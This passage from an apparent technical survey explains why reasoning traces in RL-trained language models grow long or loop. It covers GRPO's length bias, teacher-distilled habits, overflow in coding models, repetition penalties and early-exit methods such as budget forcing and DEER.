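Here $L_i$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the rollout. All the ratios start at 1, so each token's contribution to the update initially has weight $A_i/L_i$, apart from the factor $1/G$ shared by all rollouts.

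Suppose two wrong rollouts have 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, and both have an advantage of −1. The table compares GRPO's division with division by a constant, here 8,000:

| | 1,000-token rollout | 8,000-token rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Weight per token, divided by own length | −0.001 | −0.000125 |
| Weight of whole rollout, divided by own length | −1 | −1 |
| Weight per token, divided by 8,000 | −0.000125 | −0.000125 |
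| Weight of whole rollout, divided by 8,000 | −0.125 | −1 |

GRPO divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length. If one wrong answer is eight times as long as another, each of its tokens gets an eighth of the penalty. Training therefore discourages the wording of the longer answer less, and the model's wrong answers drift towards greater length. GRPO divides the reinforcement for correct answers in the same way, so each token of a correct answer one-eighth as long as another gets eight times as much, which pushes correct answers to become shorter.

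The correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant instead of the response's length. It also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on competition mathematics. Responses grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. Once the reward was rising more slowly, GRPO's responses kept growing, while the length of Dr. GRPO's stayed under control. On five test sets, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same. The researchers show these results as curves, without exact numbers. They also made both changes together, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from no longer dividing by length.

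They also found the division by length in five popular open-source training programs for PPO (proximal policy optimization), the older method that GRPO simplified. PPO's own formula doesn't include it. So earlier projects that saw length grow under PPO also had the bias. It is less clear how much the bias lengthened R1-Zero's traces, since the formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't divide by length.

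### Newer results on the length bias

The bias should matter most when rollouts for the same problem differ greatly in length, because dividing by length treats rollouts of similar length almost alike. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) found this pattern in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the standard deviation of length within a problem was 1.10 times the mean, and GRPO training left wrong responses much longer than right ones. GRPO trained stably on a distilled model whose standard deviation was 0.45 times the mean.

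Liu, Yin and colleagues found that removing the division can also make traces *longer*. They studied group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a relative of GRPO that works with the probability of a whole rollout rather than of each token. Multiplying each rollout's loss by its length, which cancels the division, had these effects on average length and on AIME 2024 accuracy:

| Model | With division | Division cancelled |
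|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 tokens, 11.8% | 3,940 tokens, 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 tokens, 76.7% | 11,014 tokens, 83.6% |

This fits the derivation, because GSPO's limits on update size discard more of the signal from wrong rollouts than from right ones. Right rollouts therefore dominate, and among those, dividing by length favours short ones. Liu, Yin and colleagues argue that in ordinary GRPO the signals from right and wrong rollouts roughly balance, so the bias has little effect. This contradicts Liu, Chen and colleagues, and the size of the effect probably varies by model.

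Correcting the bias doesn't reliably raise accuracy either. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, compared GRPO's averaging with a method that pools all the tokens in a group and gives each the same weight. Pooling has its own bias, because wrong rollouts get more total weight if they are longer. At the end of training, pooling scored lower than GRPO's averaging in one setting (43.6% against 44.8%) and higher in another (32.9% against 31.7%). According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), Dr. GRPO's correction also makes the updates noisier.

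### Problems the model can't solve

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that length grows because training data contains problems the model keeps failing. Their main argument concerns PPO and its extra network, the value model, which estimates how well an attempt will turn out. They assume that the reward arrives only at the last token, that wrong answers earn a negative reward, and that the value model's estimates change little from one token to the next. A setting called $\lambda$, usually 0.95, makes the reward's influence fade by 5% with each token further back from the end. For a trace of $T$ tokens, the average loss is then roughly

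$$L \approx -\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

where $R$ is the final reward minus the value model's last estimate. If $R = -0.5$, a wrong trace of 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.01 and one of 8,000 tokens a loss of 0.00125. Training minimizes the loss, so Fatemi and colleagues conclude that it favours longer failures and, when $R$ is positive, shorter successes.

The $T$ in this formula comes from averaging the loss over the trace. Without the averaging, the fading influence adds up to about 20 tokens' worth of reward, whether the trace is long or short. So for PPO, the argument depends on dividing the loss by the trace's length, which Liu, Chen and colleagues consider a mistake in the code.

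Fatemi and colleagues reject the explanation that GRPO lengthens traces by dividing the loss by response length, because a longer rollout also has more terms to add up. These effects cancel in a rollout's total weight, as the first table shows, but each token in a longer rollout still gets less weight. They point instead to the token that ends a response. A negative advantage makes that token less probable, so the model is more likely to continue. But it also makes every other token in the failed rollout less probable, including each "wait", so we can't tell from this alone whether the next attempt will be longer.

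In one experiment, researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every attempt earned a reward of −0.5. Responses grew longer, and the loss fell as they did. The falling loss is weak evidence of what caused the growth, because by the researchers' formula it has to fall whenever length rises. The growth itself is stronger evidence, because longer attempts earned no extra reward and so better answers can't explain it.

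When they repeated the experiment with GRPO, responses collapsed to fewer than 80 tokens. GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of responses with identical rewards, so the term that holds the model near its reference copy dominated training. Problems that a model never solves therefore can't lengthen traces under GRPO the way they do under PPO, though problems it occasionally solves still could.

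### Shortening traces with eight problems

If failure lengthens traces, training on solvable problems should shorten them. Fatemi and colleagues gave two distilled R1 models a second phase of PPO on just eight problems from the MATH training set. Each cell shows the value before and after:

| Test set | 1.5B accuracy (%) | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy (%) | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.2 → 81.0 | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9 → 90.3 | 3,718 → 2,041 |
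| AIME 2024 | 32.5 → 30.0 | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3 → 51.7 | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6 → 69.4 | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4 → 88.1 | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6 → 53.1 | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7 → 58.1 | 1,093 → 701 |

AMC is an easier competition than AIME, and MMLU-STEM consists of multiple-choice science questions. The researchers describe accuracy as preserved or improved. That is true of the average, but all six mathematics scores fell by one to three points. The researchers had also picked versions of the models because their responses were short.

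The experiment shows that a large part of these traces was unnecessary. It doesn't show that unsolved problems caused the extra length, because both models had learned to write long traces by imitating R1, without any reinforcement learning of their own.

### Habits copied from a teacher

A student model fine-tuned on a teacher's traces can learn to recheck its answers even if nothing rewards rechecking. Suppose a teacher's trace reaches 17 × 24 = 408 and continues with "check it the other way". Fine-tuning makes the student more likely to write both the multiplication and the check. The student then checks its answers where the teacher would have, whether or not they need checking. Selecting only traces with correct answers doesn't remove the habit, because a trace with a needless check usually still ends in the correct answer.

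The measurements by Zhai and colleagues are consistent with this. On MATH500, 69% of R1's steps came after its first correct forced answer, as did 61% of a 7-billion-parameter student's steps. The student can't have learned to produce these extra steps from a reward of its own. It might have learned some of this before distillation, though, since ordinary text also contains second thoughts. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, and found a fair amount of self-correction in its responses, such as "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

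Removing all rechecks from the training examples might be a mistake. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), reports that rechecks rarely change a model's final answer, but that training on traces with rechecks makes its first answer more accurate. Rechecks may therefore be more useful in the training examples than in the model's own output.

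### How much of the growth is useful?

Growth in trace length looks accidental when it continues after the reward has levelled off, as in the GRPO run by Liu, Chen and colleagues. Long wrong answers also look accidental when a change in the averaging removes them without reducing accuracy. Growth on harder problems seems more likely to be useful, but length alone doesn't show whether it is. *Know When to Stop* (2026) analysed 960 traces on AIME 2024 and found that wrong traces contained more unproductive self-reflection than right ones of similar length. Problem difficulty could explain some of that difference.

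Nohara and colleagues tested more directly whether longer responses are more accurate. They trained versions of the same model with length penalties of different strengths, and one without a penalty. For Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, the best penalized version scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the unpenalized one scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. On the harder AIME 2025, accuracy kept rising with length, from 13.3% to 21.5%.

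In most settings, the answer each version gave most often over many attempts was correct on more problems as traces grew, even where the average attempt had stopped improving or got worse. Longer traces led the model towards the right answer more often, but single attempts also strayed from it more often. Someone who samples many attempts and takes the most common answer may therefore benefit from length that hurts someone who runs the model once.

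## Why do some traces never end?

A model has to learn from its training when to write the marker that closes a trace. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev et al., 2026) describes how the software company JetBrains trained a coding model with a thinking variant. When an example didn't fit into a training sequence of 131,072 tokens, JetBrains dropped it instead of cutting it short, which should keep traces without an ending out of the data. During reinforcement learning, it also reduced the reward gradually as a response neared the maximum length. Even so, many models sometimes think until the budget runs out.

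### Overflow and loops

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, define reasoning-trace overflow for a budget of $B$ tokens that the trace and the answer share. If $|y_r|$ is the length of the trace and $|y_a|$ the length of the answer, overflow means

$$|y_r| = B \quad\text{and}\quad |y_a| = 0$$

A trace overflows when the model uses its whole token budget on thinking and writes no answer. Overflow doesn't mean the trace would never have ended, since a trace that overflows at 32,000 tokens might have finished at 40,000.

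A reasoning loop is a stretch of trace in which the same text or argument keeps recurring. Programs can easily detect repeated text but not repeated arguments. Twist and colleagues take the last 64 characters of a trace, find the nearest earlier copy, and follow the pattern backwards. They count a loop if the repeated stretch covers at least 2,000 characters and three full cycles. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, count a loop if some run of 30 consecutive words or tokens appears at least 20 times. When they loosened the threshold to ten appearances of a run of ten, one model's loop rate rose from 4% to 49%. Nearly all the additional cases they inspected were harmless, such as a formula the model kept using.

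### How often coding models run out of room

Twist and colleagues gave seven open models a budget of 32,000 tokens, which is generous for a single programming task. The models were Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Llama-R1-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1), OLMo3-7B, and Nvidia's OpenReason-7B and CodeReason-7B. All used greedy decoding, always writing the most probable next token.

| Benchmark | Task | Overflow |
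|---|---|---|
| EvalPlus | Write a small function | Rare for most models, but 27.7% for OpenReason-7B |
| BigCodeBench | Write practical code using many libraries | Generally lower than on competition problems |
| LiveCodeBench and CodeContests | Solve programming-competition problems | Substantial for several models |
| CRUXEval, output | Predict what a short function returns | Low for most models |
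| CRUXEval, input | Find an input that produces a given output | High for Llama-R1-8B and both Nvidia models |

On several pairings of model and benchmark, more than half of all responses overflowed. Long answers can't be the only cause, because responses also overflowed on CRUXEval, where the answer is a short value. Finding an input there means working backwards from a result, which may lead to a long search. Within the Qwen family, the larger models overflowed less on every benchmark, and Qwen3-32B almost never overflowed outside the competition problems.

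A loop appeared in 94% of the traces that overflowed. The share was between 85% and 100% for every model except OLMo3-7B, at 62%. The detector found no loop in 99% of the traces that passed 16,000 tokens and still led to an answer, but it starts from the end of the trace, so it can't find a loop that the model entered and later escaped. The results show that a trace still running at 32,000 tokens is usually repeating itself, but they don't show how often models get out of loops.

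Overflow can hide the benefit of thinking. Some models that often overflowed did as well or better with thinking switched off, partly because they then always wrote an answer. But Qwen3-32B scored 25 points higher with thinking than without it on LiveCodeBench, and 30 points higher on CodeContests.

Asking models to think less had mixed results. One prompt told them to consider inputs, outputs, edge cases and design choices briefly instead of reasoning step by step. It cut Qwen3-8B's average overflow from 21.4% to 3.6% at similar accuracy. The same prompt, and another asking for brevity, lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 17 to 19 points, although that model had little overflow to reduce. Llama-R1-8B still overflowed on more than 34% of tasks under its best prompt, and CodeReason-7B on more than 45%. Every prompt made OpenReason-7B worse. Stating a limit of 8,000 tokens substantially reduced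 the share of traces above that length only for OLMo3-7B, from 36% to 22%.

Forcing the model to close its trace worked better. Twist and colleagues inserted the closing marker at set lengths from 0 to 28,000 tokens, in steps of 4,000. With a moderate limit, CodeReason-7B's accuracy rose by almost 20 points. The number of tokens Llama-R1-8B used per correct answer, including those spent on failed attempts, fell from about 300,000 to about 61,000. OpenReason-7B did best on average with no thinking at all. They picked the best limit for each model after seeing the results, so a developer who has to choose one in advance should expect smaller gains.

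Greedy decoding probably also raised the overflow rates, because models loop most in that setting. In experiments by Pipis and colleagues, every model looped less often as the researchers added randomness.

### When the useful step is hard to recognise

Pipis and colleagues ran nine open reasoning models on AIME problems, with 20 responses for each problem and setting. These are the shares of responses that looped under greedy decoding:

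| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen distilled from R1 (1.5B, 7B, 32B) | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 (1.5B, 7B) and its teacher, QwQ-32B | 30% | 10% | 4% |

The OpenThinker3 models in the second row learned from traces that QwQ-32B wrote. If the 1.5-billion-parameter student had copied its teacher's probabilities perfectly, it would loop in about 4% of responses, but it loops in 30%. Copying loops from the teacher therefore can't explain most of the student's loops. Pipis and colleagues conclude that a major cause is error in learning, meaning the gap between the probabilities in the training data and those the student ends up with. The same student looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest, which supports this conclusion.

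To show how such errors turn into loops, they prove a small proposition. Suppose a teacher meets $n$ kinds of situation equally often, and each kind calls for a different useful step. The teacher takes that step with probability $1-p$. With probability $p$ it does something easy that makes no progress, such as restating the problem. The student can't tell the $n$ situations apart, so it has to use the same probabilities in all of them: $q_0$ for the easy action and $q_i$ for useful step $i$. Training minimises the average loss

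$$\ell = -p\log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

and the minimum lies at $q_0 = p$ and $q_i = (1-p)/n$. In other words, the student does best by matching how often each action occurs overall.

Suppose the teacher takes an easy action, such as restating the problem, with probability $p = 0.3$ and the useful step with probability 0.70. Under greedy decoding, it always makes progress. The student cannot distinguish between $n = 5$ equally likely situations, each with a different useful step, so it gives each of these steps a probability of $0.70/5 = 0.14$. The easy action is the same in every situation and keeps its probability of 0.30. The useful steps still total 0.70, but the easy action is now the single most probable one, so greedy decoding picks it. The same is true for any $n$ of three or more, whereas with two useful steps each would get 0.35 and the student would move on.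 If restating the problem leaves the student facing the same choice, it will restate the problem again.

A real model takes everything it has written so far as input, so it might be able to detect that it is going in circles. Pipis and colleagues tested this by training a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on a maze with the same numbers. The maze has a start, a junction and five branches, one of which leads to the goal. The training examples were walks that moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. The trained model often shuttled between the start and the junction. Under greedy decoding it reached the goal in 5.5% of mazes, well below the 20% expected from picking a branch at random. In mazes with shorter branches, where the right one is easier to learn, the loops disappeared.

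Something similar happened on an AIME problem about sorting letters into two-letter words. OpenThinker3-1.5B counted the possible pairings correctly, then repeated that "the word is the two letters in order" until the budget ran out. The researchers cut the trace just before this loop and had the model and its teacher continue it. In five greedy attempts each, the student always looped and the teacher never did. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7, a moderate amount of randomness. A judge model found a key insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's.

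This account also suggests why ordinary chat models loop less. They learn from text with less restating and backtracking, so they have fewer easy circular actions to fall back on. Models generally loop more on hard problems, but the Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easy ones, often because they had found the answer and then kept writing that they would now present it.

### Errors that recur

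A model can also loop when it has learned the probabilities almost correctly. In another version of the maze, each example walk took one of the five branches at random, followed it to its end, and returned to the start if the goal wasn't there. A model that had learned perfectly would give each branch a probability of 0.20. The trained model gave some branches slightly more and others slightly less.

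These small errors did harm because they tended to persist from one visit to the next. The branch that the model slightly favoured on its first visit was usually still its favourite on the next, and greedy decoding turns a slight preference into a fixed choice. On average, the model entered its most-visited branch almost 12 times, and it reached the goal in only 44% of mazes.

At least part of the model's preference doesn't come from copying its earlier choice. Pipis and colleagues looked at the branch that the model ranked second, which greedy decoding never picks, and found that it also stayed the same across 60% of consecutive visits.

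The same student model showed this pattern on a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It set up the conditions correctly, then left the last digit out of one of its sums and reached a contradiction. It detected the contradiction and started again, but repeated the mistake about five more times. The model was moving forward, so avoiding the next step doesn't explain this loop. The teacher corrected the mistake in all five of its greedy continuations from the first contradiction.

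In the maze, changing the example walks to slightly favour untried branches fixed the problem. Under greedy decoding, the trained model then never entered a branch twice and always found the goal. An untried branch is much harder to define in a mathematical argument.

### How loops begin in longer traces

The mazes isolate single causes, but in real traces several may act together. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built a set of 700 problems to provoke loops, from calculating long decimals to logical paradoxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They separated number loops, in which digits recur, from statement loops, in which sentences do. These are the rates for some of their reasoning models:

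| Model | Number loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen distilled from R1, 7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen distilled from R1, 14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| Qwen distilled from R1, 32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. The table suggests a partial explanation. Statement loops become rarer with size in both Qwen families, but number loops do not follow this pattern, and in Qwen3 they become more common. Combining the two rates therefore hides the decline in statement loops in Qwen3. Number loops are also a different kind of failure, because long division can produce digits that really do repeat, and the model then has to stop at the right place. Models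 without reasoning training had about as many number loops as reasoning models, but very few statement loops.

Statement loops tend to begin when the model can't solve the problem but keeps starting over instead of stopping. Duan and colleagues sorted the sentences of looping traces into 200 groups according to the model's internal state. The sequence of groups began to repeat well before the wording did, which means that the model was already going round the same ideas in different sentences. In a comparison of 50 looping and 50 normal traces, words such as "But" and "Wait" were most frequent just before the verbatim repetition began. That fits the idea that failed attempts at correction lead into loops, but it doesn't show that these words cause the loops, since a stuck model would write more of these words anyway.

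In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs of trouble in a model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. They sorted traces into direct answers, useful reflection, excessive reflection and persistent looping. Traces that ended in loops at first looked much like direct answers, but over time their attention shifted towards the text that the model had just written. On questions with a missing premise, a classifier trained on such signs put the probability of trouble above 50% after about 450 tokens on average, while repetition began after about 4,450. Those averages cover only traces that went wrong, so they don't measure false alarms.

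Hostile inputs can also provoke runaway traces. Zhang and colleagues relied mostly on deliberately provoked failures because spontaneous ones were too rare to collect in large numbers. Loops that arise spontaneously may begin differently from provoked ones.

### Repetition that feeds itself

Once a loop has started, each repetition makes the next more likely. In both of the AIME traces above, the probability of the model's top choice rose towards 1 after the final loop began. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, measured this directly by giving eleven models sentences repeated up to 200 times and recording the probability each model gave to another repetition. Depending on the model, it took from 5 to 71 repetitions before half the sentences had a probability of at least 0.9 at every token.

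Models may pick up this habit from very little data. Pipis and colleagues replaced one in a thousand maze examples with a walk that went back and forth between the start and the junction. The change barely affected the model's first choices, but after the model had gone back a few times, its probability of doing so again climbed towards 1. At a temperature of 0.2, which adds a little randomness, the average number of returns to the start rose from 6 to 34. Ordinary training text contains some passages that repeat many times, and these might have a similar effect.

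Attention may explain what happens inside the model during a loop. Duan and colleagues found that models attend mostly to the first few tokens and the most recent ones. In a loop, the recent tokens are all repetitions, so the model bases its next token largely on them. To test whether attention helps cause loops, Zhang and colleagues shifted it back towards its normal pattern while the model was writing. Across five models, the share of provoked traces that ended in loops fell from 37.0% to 27.2%, and accuracy on ordinary questions rose slightly. Attention therefore seems to help sustain loops, though nearly three quarters of them still occurred after the change.

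A stronger model can also get stuck when it continues a trace that has already gone wrong. In the problem about divisibility by 22, the student later got stuck checking the same few sums. When QwQ-32B took over at that point, it got stuck too in all five greedy attempts, although it had easily escaped the earlier contradiction.

### Why a higher temperature leaves traces long

Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature $T$, the model raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature near 0 amounts to greedy decoding, and a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are. Many developers recommend a fairly high temperature for reasoning models to avoid loops.

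The numbers from the proposition show what this can and can't achieve. Suppose that any action except the right step brings the model back to the same choice. The average number of tries before it takes the right step is then 1 divided by that step's probability:

| Temperature | Student's probability of the easy action | Student's probability of the right step | Student's average tries | Teacher's average tries |
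|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | never succeeds | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 50 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 9.6 | 1.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 7.1 | 1.4 |

Randomness lets the student escape the loop but doesn't help it choose the right step. Even at infinite temperature, where all six actions are equally likely, the student would need six tries on average to pick the right one. The teacher does best with no randomness.

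Pipis and colleagues saw the same thing in their mazes. In a version where the example walks sometimes explored wrong branches, the model at temperature 1 needed 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect student. It reached the goal within its token budget in 72% of mazes, while the perfect student almost always did. When the learning errors were small, as in the maze where every branch was equally likely, raising the temperature solved the problem. The model found the goal about 99% of the time, and at temperature 1 its walks were as short as a perfect student's. On AIME, higher temperatures removed most of the loops, but the OpenThinker3 students still wrote much longer traces than their teacher, which suggests that their learning errors are of the larger kind.

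Temperature also fails against some loops. In the tests by Duan and colleagues, number loops persisted at a temperature of 1.

### When a repetition penalty breaks a loop

Most systems don't sample from the full list of possible tokens. A common setting called top-p keeps only as many of the most probable tokens as it takes to reach a total probability such as 0.9. This prevents odd choices in normal text, but it can trap the model in a loop. If the token that continues the loop has a probability of 0.9 or more, top-p keeps only that token, so the model has to choose it. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. Lowering the temperature first reduces the probability needed to lock a position, to 0.823 at a temperature of 0.7.

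Without top-p, a loop always has some chance of ending, but the chance may be too small to matter. If each token continues the loop with probability 0.9999, the loop will last at least 3,000 tokens about 74% of the time. On prompts asking for structured text such as tables, lists and JSON, Qwen3-4B at a temperature of 0.6 looped to the length limit in 53 of 360 responses without top-p, and in 59 with its default settings.

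Repetition penalties lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Whether they can break a loop depends on whether they keep growing. A token with a probability of 0.99 has log-odds of 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 0.99/0.01), and top-p locks a token at log-odds of 2.2 or more. A fixed penalty of 2 lowers the log-odds to about 2.6, so the token stays locked. After 200 repetitions, typical log-odds in the eleven models ranged from 6 to 18, which is far too high for a small fixed penalty to unlock the token. A penalty that grows with every repetition will eventually exceed any such value.

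Chen and Wang tested this on 150 repeated passages for each model. A passage counted as locked if it had no exit at any point in the last ten repetitions:

| Setting, with top-p at 0.9 | Locked passages, range across models |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 71–100% |
| Fixed penalty for any token already used | 19–100% |
| Penalty for each use within the last 64 tokens | 15–99% |
| Penalty for each use in the whole text | 0% |
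| DRY | 0–2% |

Counting only the last 64 tokens caps the penalty, because a token can't appear more than 64 times in them. DRY, short for "don't repeat yourself", instead uses a penalty that grows exponentially with the length of the repeated passage that the next token would extend. If that passage is $m$ tokens long, the default penalty is $0.8 \times 1.75^{m-2}$ for any $m$ of at least 2.

DRY is less effective against loops made of short lines, though, because it restarts its match count at every line break, colon, quotation mark and asterisk to protect formatting. With six tokens between these marks, the match can't exceed five tokens and the penalty can't exceed 4.3. With eight tokens, the penalty can reach 13.1. In a test that varied this spacing, 61% of the locked passages stayed locked under DRY at six tokens and 0.2% at eight.

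Chen and Wang's remedy is to count how many times the same continuation has already occurred, regardless of punctuation, and to increase the penalty exponentially with that number. They compared the options on 1,800 structured responses from five models:

| Penalty | Responses with a loop | Loops that reached the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| DRY | 167 | 150 |
| DRY plus the count | 34 | 0 |
| The count alone | 92 | 1 |

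The count alone looks like the best choice for reasoning. DRY lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 points, because it penalises matches of only a few tokens and a derivation has to reuse its expressions. The count alone kept accuracy at the default level. However, the count can still interfere when a user wants repetition. On a strict copying test, the two models succeeded 76 and 62 times out of 160 with the count, compared with 126 and 120 by default.

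These penalties act on repeated wording, so they would do little to stop a model from repeating an argument in new words. The student that restarted its divisibility proof was wrong about a sum, and penalizing the old sentences could lead it to state the same mistake differently.

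## How can a trace be stopped while the model is running?

The program running a model controls the text the model continues from, so it can end a trace by writing the closing marker. This needs no training. The hard part is deciding when to do so, and methods for this range from a fixed limit to signals read from inside the network.

### Closing the trace at a limit

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced budget forcing. The paper's model, s1-32B, is an ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 1,000 questions with traces written by one of Google's Gemini models. To limit its thinking, a program counts the tokens in the trace. At the limit, the program adds the closing marker, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", and the model writes an answer from whatever the trace contains. If a trace for 17 × 24 stops after "17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 68", the model only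 has to add the two products. If it stops after 340, the model has to calculate 17 × 4 and add it to 340 without written working.

Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, gradually tightened the token limit for s1-32B and three other models, two of them ordinary chat models. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell for all four. The chat models started losing correct answers once the limit was about 100 tokens too short, while s1-32B could still answer correctly with a third of its usual output. Accuracy rises with the limit much as it does in OpenAI's curve for o1. But the top of Wu's curve is the model's score with no limit, so the curve measures how much accuracy the model loses when its output is cut short.

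### Prolonging the trace with "Wait"

Budget forcing can also lengthen a trace. When the model is about to write the closing marker, the program blocks the marker and adds "Wait", and the model continues reasoning. In one example, s1-32B counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to end its reasoning. After the program added "Wait", the model recounted and found three.

With this method, s1-32B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, which is two more problems out of 30. The gain levelled off by the sixth extension, and blocking the marker too often sent the model into loops. The choice of word made little difference. After two extensions, "Wait" gave 53.3% on AIME, while "Hmm" and "Alternatively" stayed at 50.0%, a gap of one problem.

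Wu's later tests were less encouraging. The accuracy of s1-32B rose after the fourth "Wait" and fell after the fifth, because the model kept switching between answers to the same problem. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 kept the same answer in 98.9% of cases after the first "Wait", and its accuracy stayed at 77.8%. DeepSeek-V3 repeated its previous response word for word 87% of the time after the second "Wait". For the last two models, though, Wu added the word after a finished response and sent back the whole conversation instead of extending an open trace.

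### Asking for brevity

The alternative is to tell the model how long to think. Muennighoff and colleagues found that budget forcing always kept s1-32B within its limit, while a token limit stated in the prompt worked in 40% of test runs and a limit on the number of steps worked in 60%. The model couldn't count tokens reliably even after being trained to, and it wrote longer steps when it was allowed fewer. Wu told the distilled R1 model to stop reasoning and give its best guess, but it kept reasoning, so Wu dropped it from the test of limits.

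When models do comply, they may leave out working they need. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, gave Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking a word budget in the prompt. It wrote 55.5% fewer tokens, and its average accuracy over five benchmarks dropped from 81.7% to 54.3%. Accuracy on GPQA stayed at 72.7%, but on AIME 2025 it fell from 83.3% to 20.0%. In the overflow experiments, the same kind of request had helped some coding models and hurt others.

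The first words of the response can matter more than the instruction. In *Mid-Think* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B scored 21.3% on AIME problems in its no-thinking mode, where the prompt contains an empty, closed trace. Adding the word "Okay" after that trace raised the score to 55.3%, compared with 71.6% for normal thinking. Traces in the training data usually start with "Okay", and a model trained on traces that start with "We need" reacted to "We" instead. Combining the empty trace with "Okay" gives a medium setting. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B scored 40.8% with 760 tokens, 49.7% with 2,212 in the medium setting, and 65.9% with 9,931 at full length.

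### Signals that the answer has settled

A fixed limit is too short for some problems and too long for others. Early-exit methods instead look for signs that the model has reached its answer.

One sign that the program can stop a trace is the model's confidence in its answer. To measure this, the program forces the model to give a trial answer partway through the trace and reads the probabilities the model gives to that answer's tokens. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes a variant that stops the trace at low entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the options.

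Another sign is agreement. The program asks for trial answers repeatedly and stops once they match. Dynasor, one such method, asks at fixed intervals.

The remaining option is to read the model's activations, the numbers the network computes for each token. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these activations whether the current answer is right. *The Halt Vector* (Jayabahu and Adeleke, 2026) cites an earlier probe that saved about 24% of tokens with no loss of accuracy.

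### Stopping when a trial answer is confident

The best-known confidence method is DEER, short for "dynamic early exit in reasoning", from Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*. It works like this:

1. The model writes its trace until it produces "Wait", which often marks a change of direction.
2. The program replaces "Wait" with a request for the final answer, and the model writes a trial answer.
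3. The program takes the highest token probability at each of the answer's $n$ positions and averages them:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{a}\, p_i(a)$$

4. If $C$ is above a threshold, usually 0.95, the program closes the trace and the model writes its answer. Otherwise the program deletes the trial answer and the model goes on from where it was.

On four mathematics and science benchmarks, DEER shortened the output of four distilled R1 models by 31% to 43% on average and raised their accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points. The final version of the paper, published in 2026, covers 11 models and ten benchmarks. It reports traces 19% to 80% shorter and accuracy 0.3 to 5.0 points higher.

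Some of the improvement may come from the first version's use of greedy decoding, which makes loops more likely. Ending a looping trace early can recover an answer that the loop would have prevented. When Jayabahu and Adeleke re-ran DEER on the 7-billion-parameter model, 23% to 53% of the greedy traces on the harder sets hit the length limit when run without early exit. Even so, DEER lowered accuracy by 8.4 points on AMC and 6.7 on AIME 2024, where Yang, Si and colleagues had found gains of 12.5 and 6.6 points for the same model. Each AIME change amounts to two problems.

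### Waiting until the reasoning repeats itself

Min and colleagues argue that a trial answer can look settled while the model is still exploring or correcting itself. Their method, PUMA, therefore first checks whether the trace is still adding anything new. A small embedding model turns each step into a list of numbers, so that steps with similar content get similar lists. Min and colleagues trained it to separate steps that make progress from steps that restate earlier ones. If a step's similarity to the previous step is above 0.35, PUMA flags the step and prompts the model for a trial answer.

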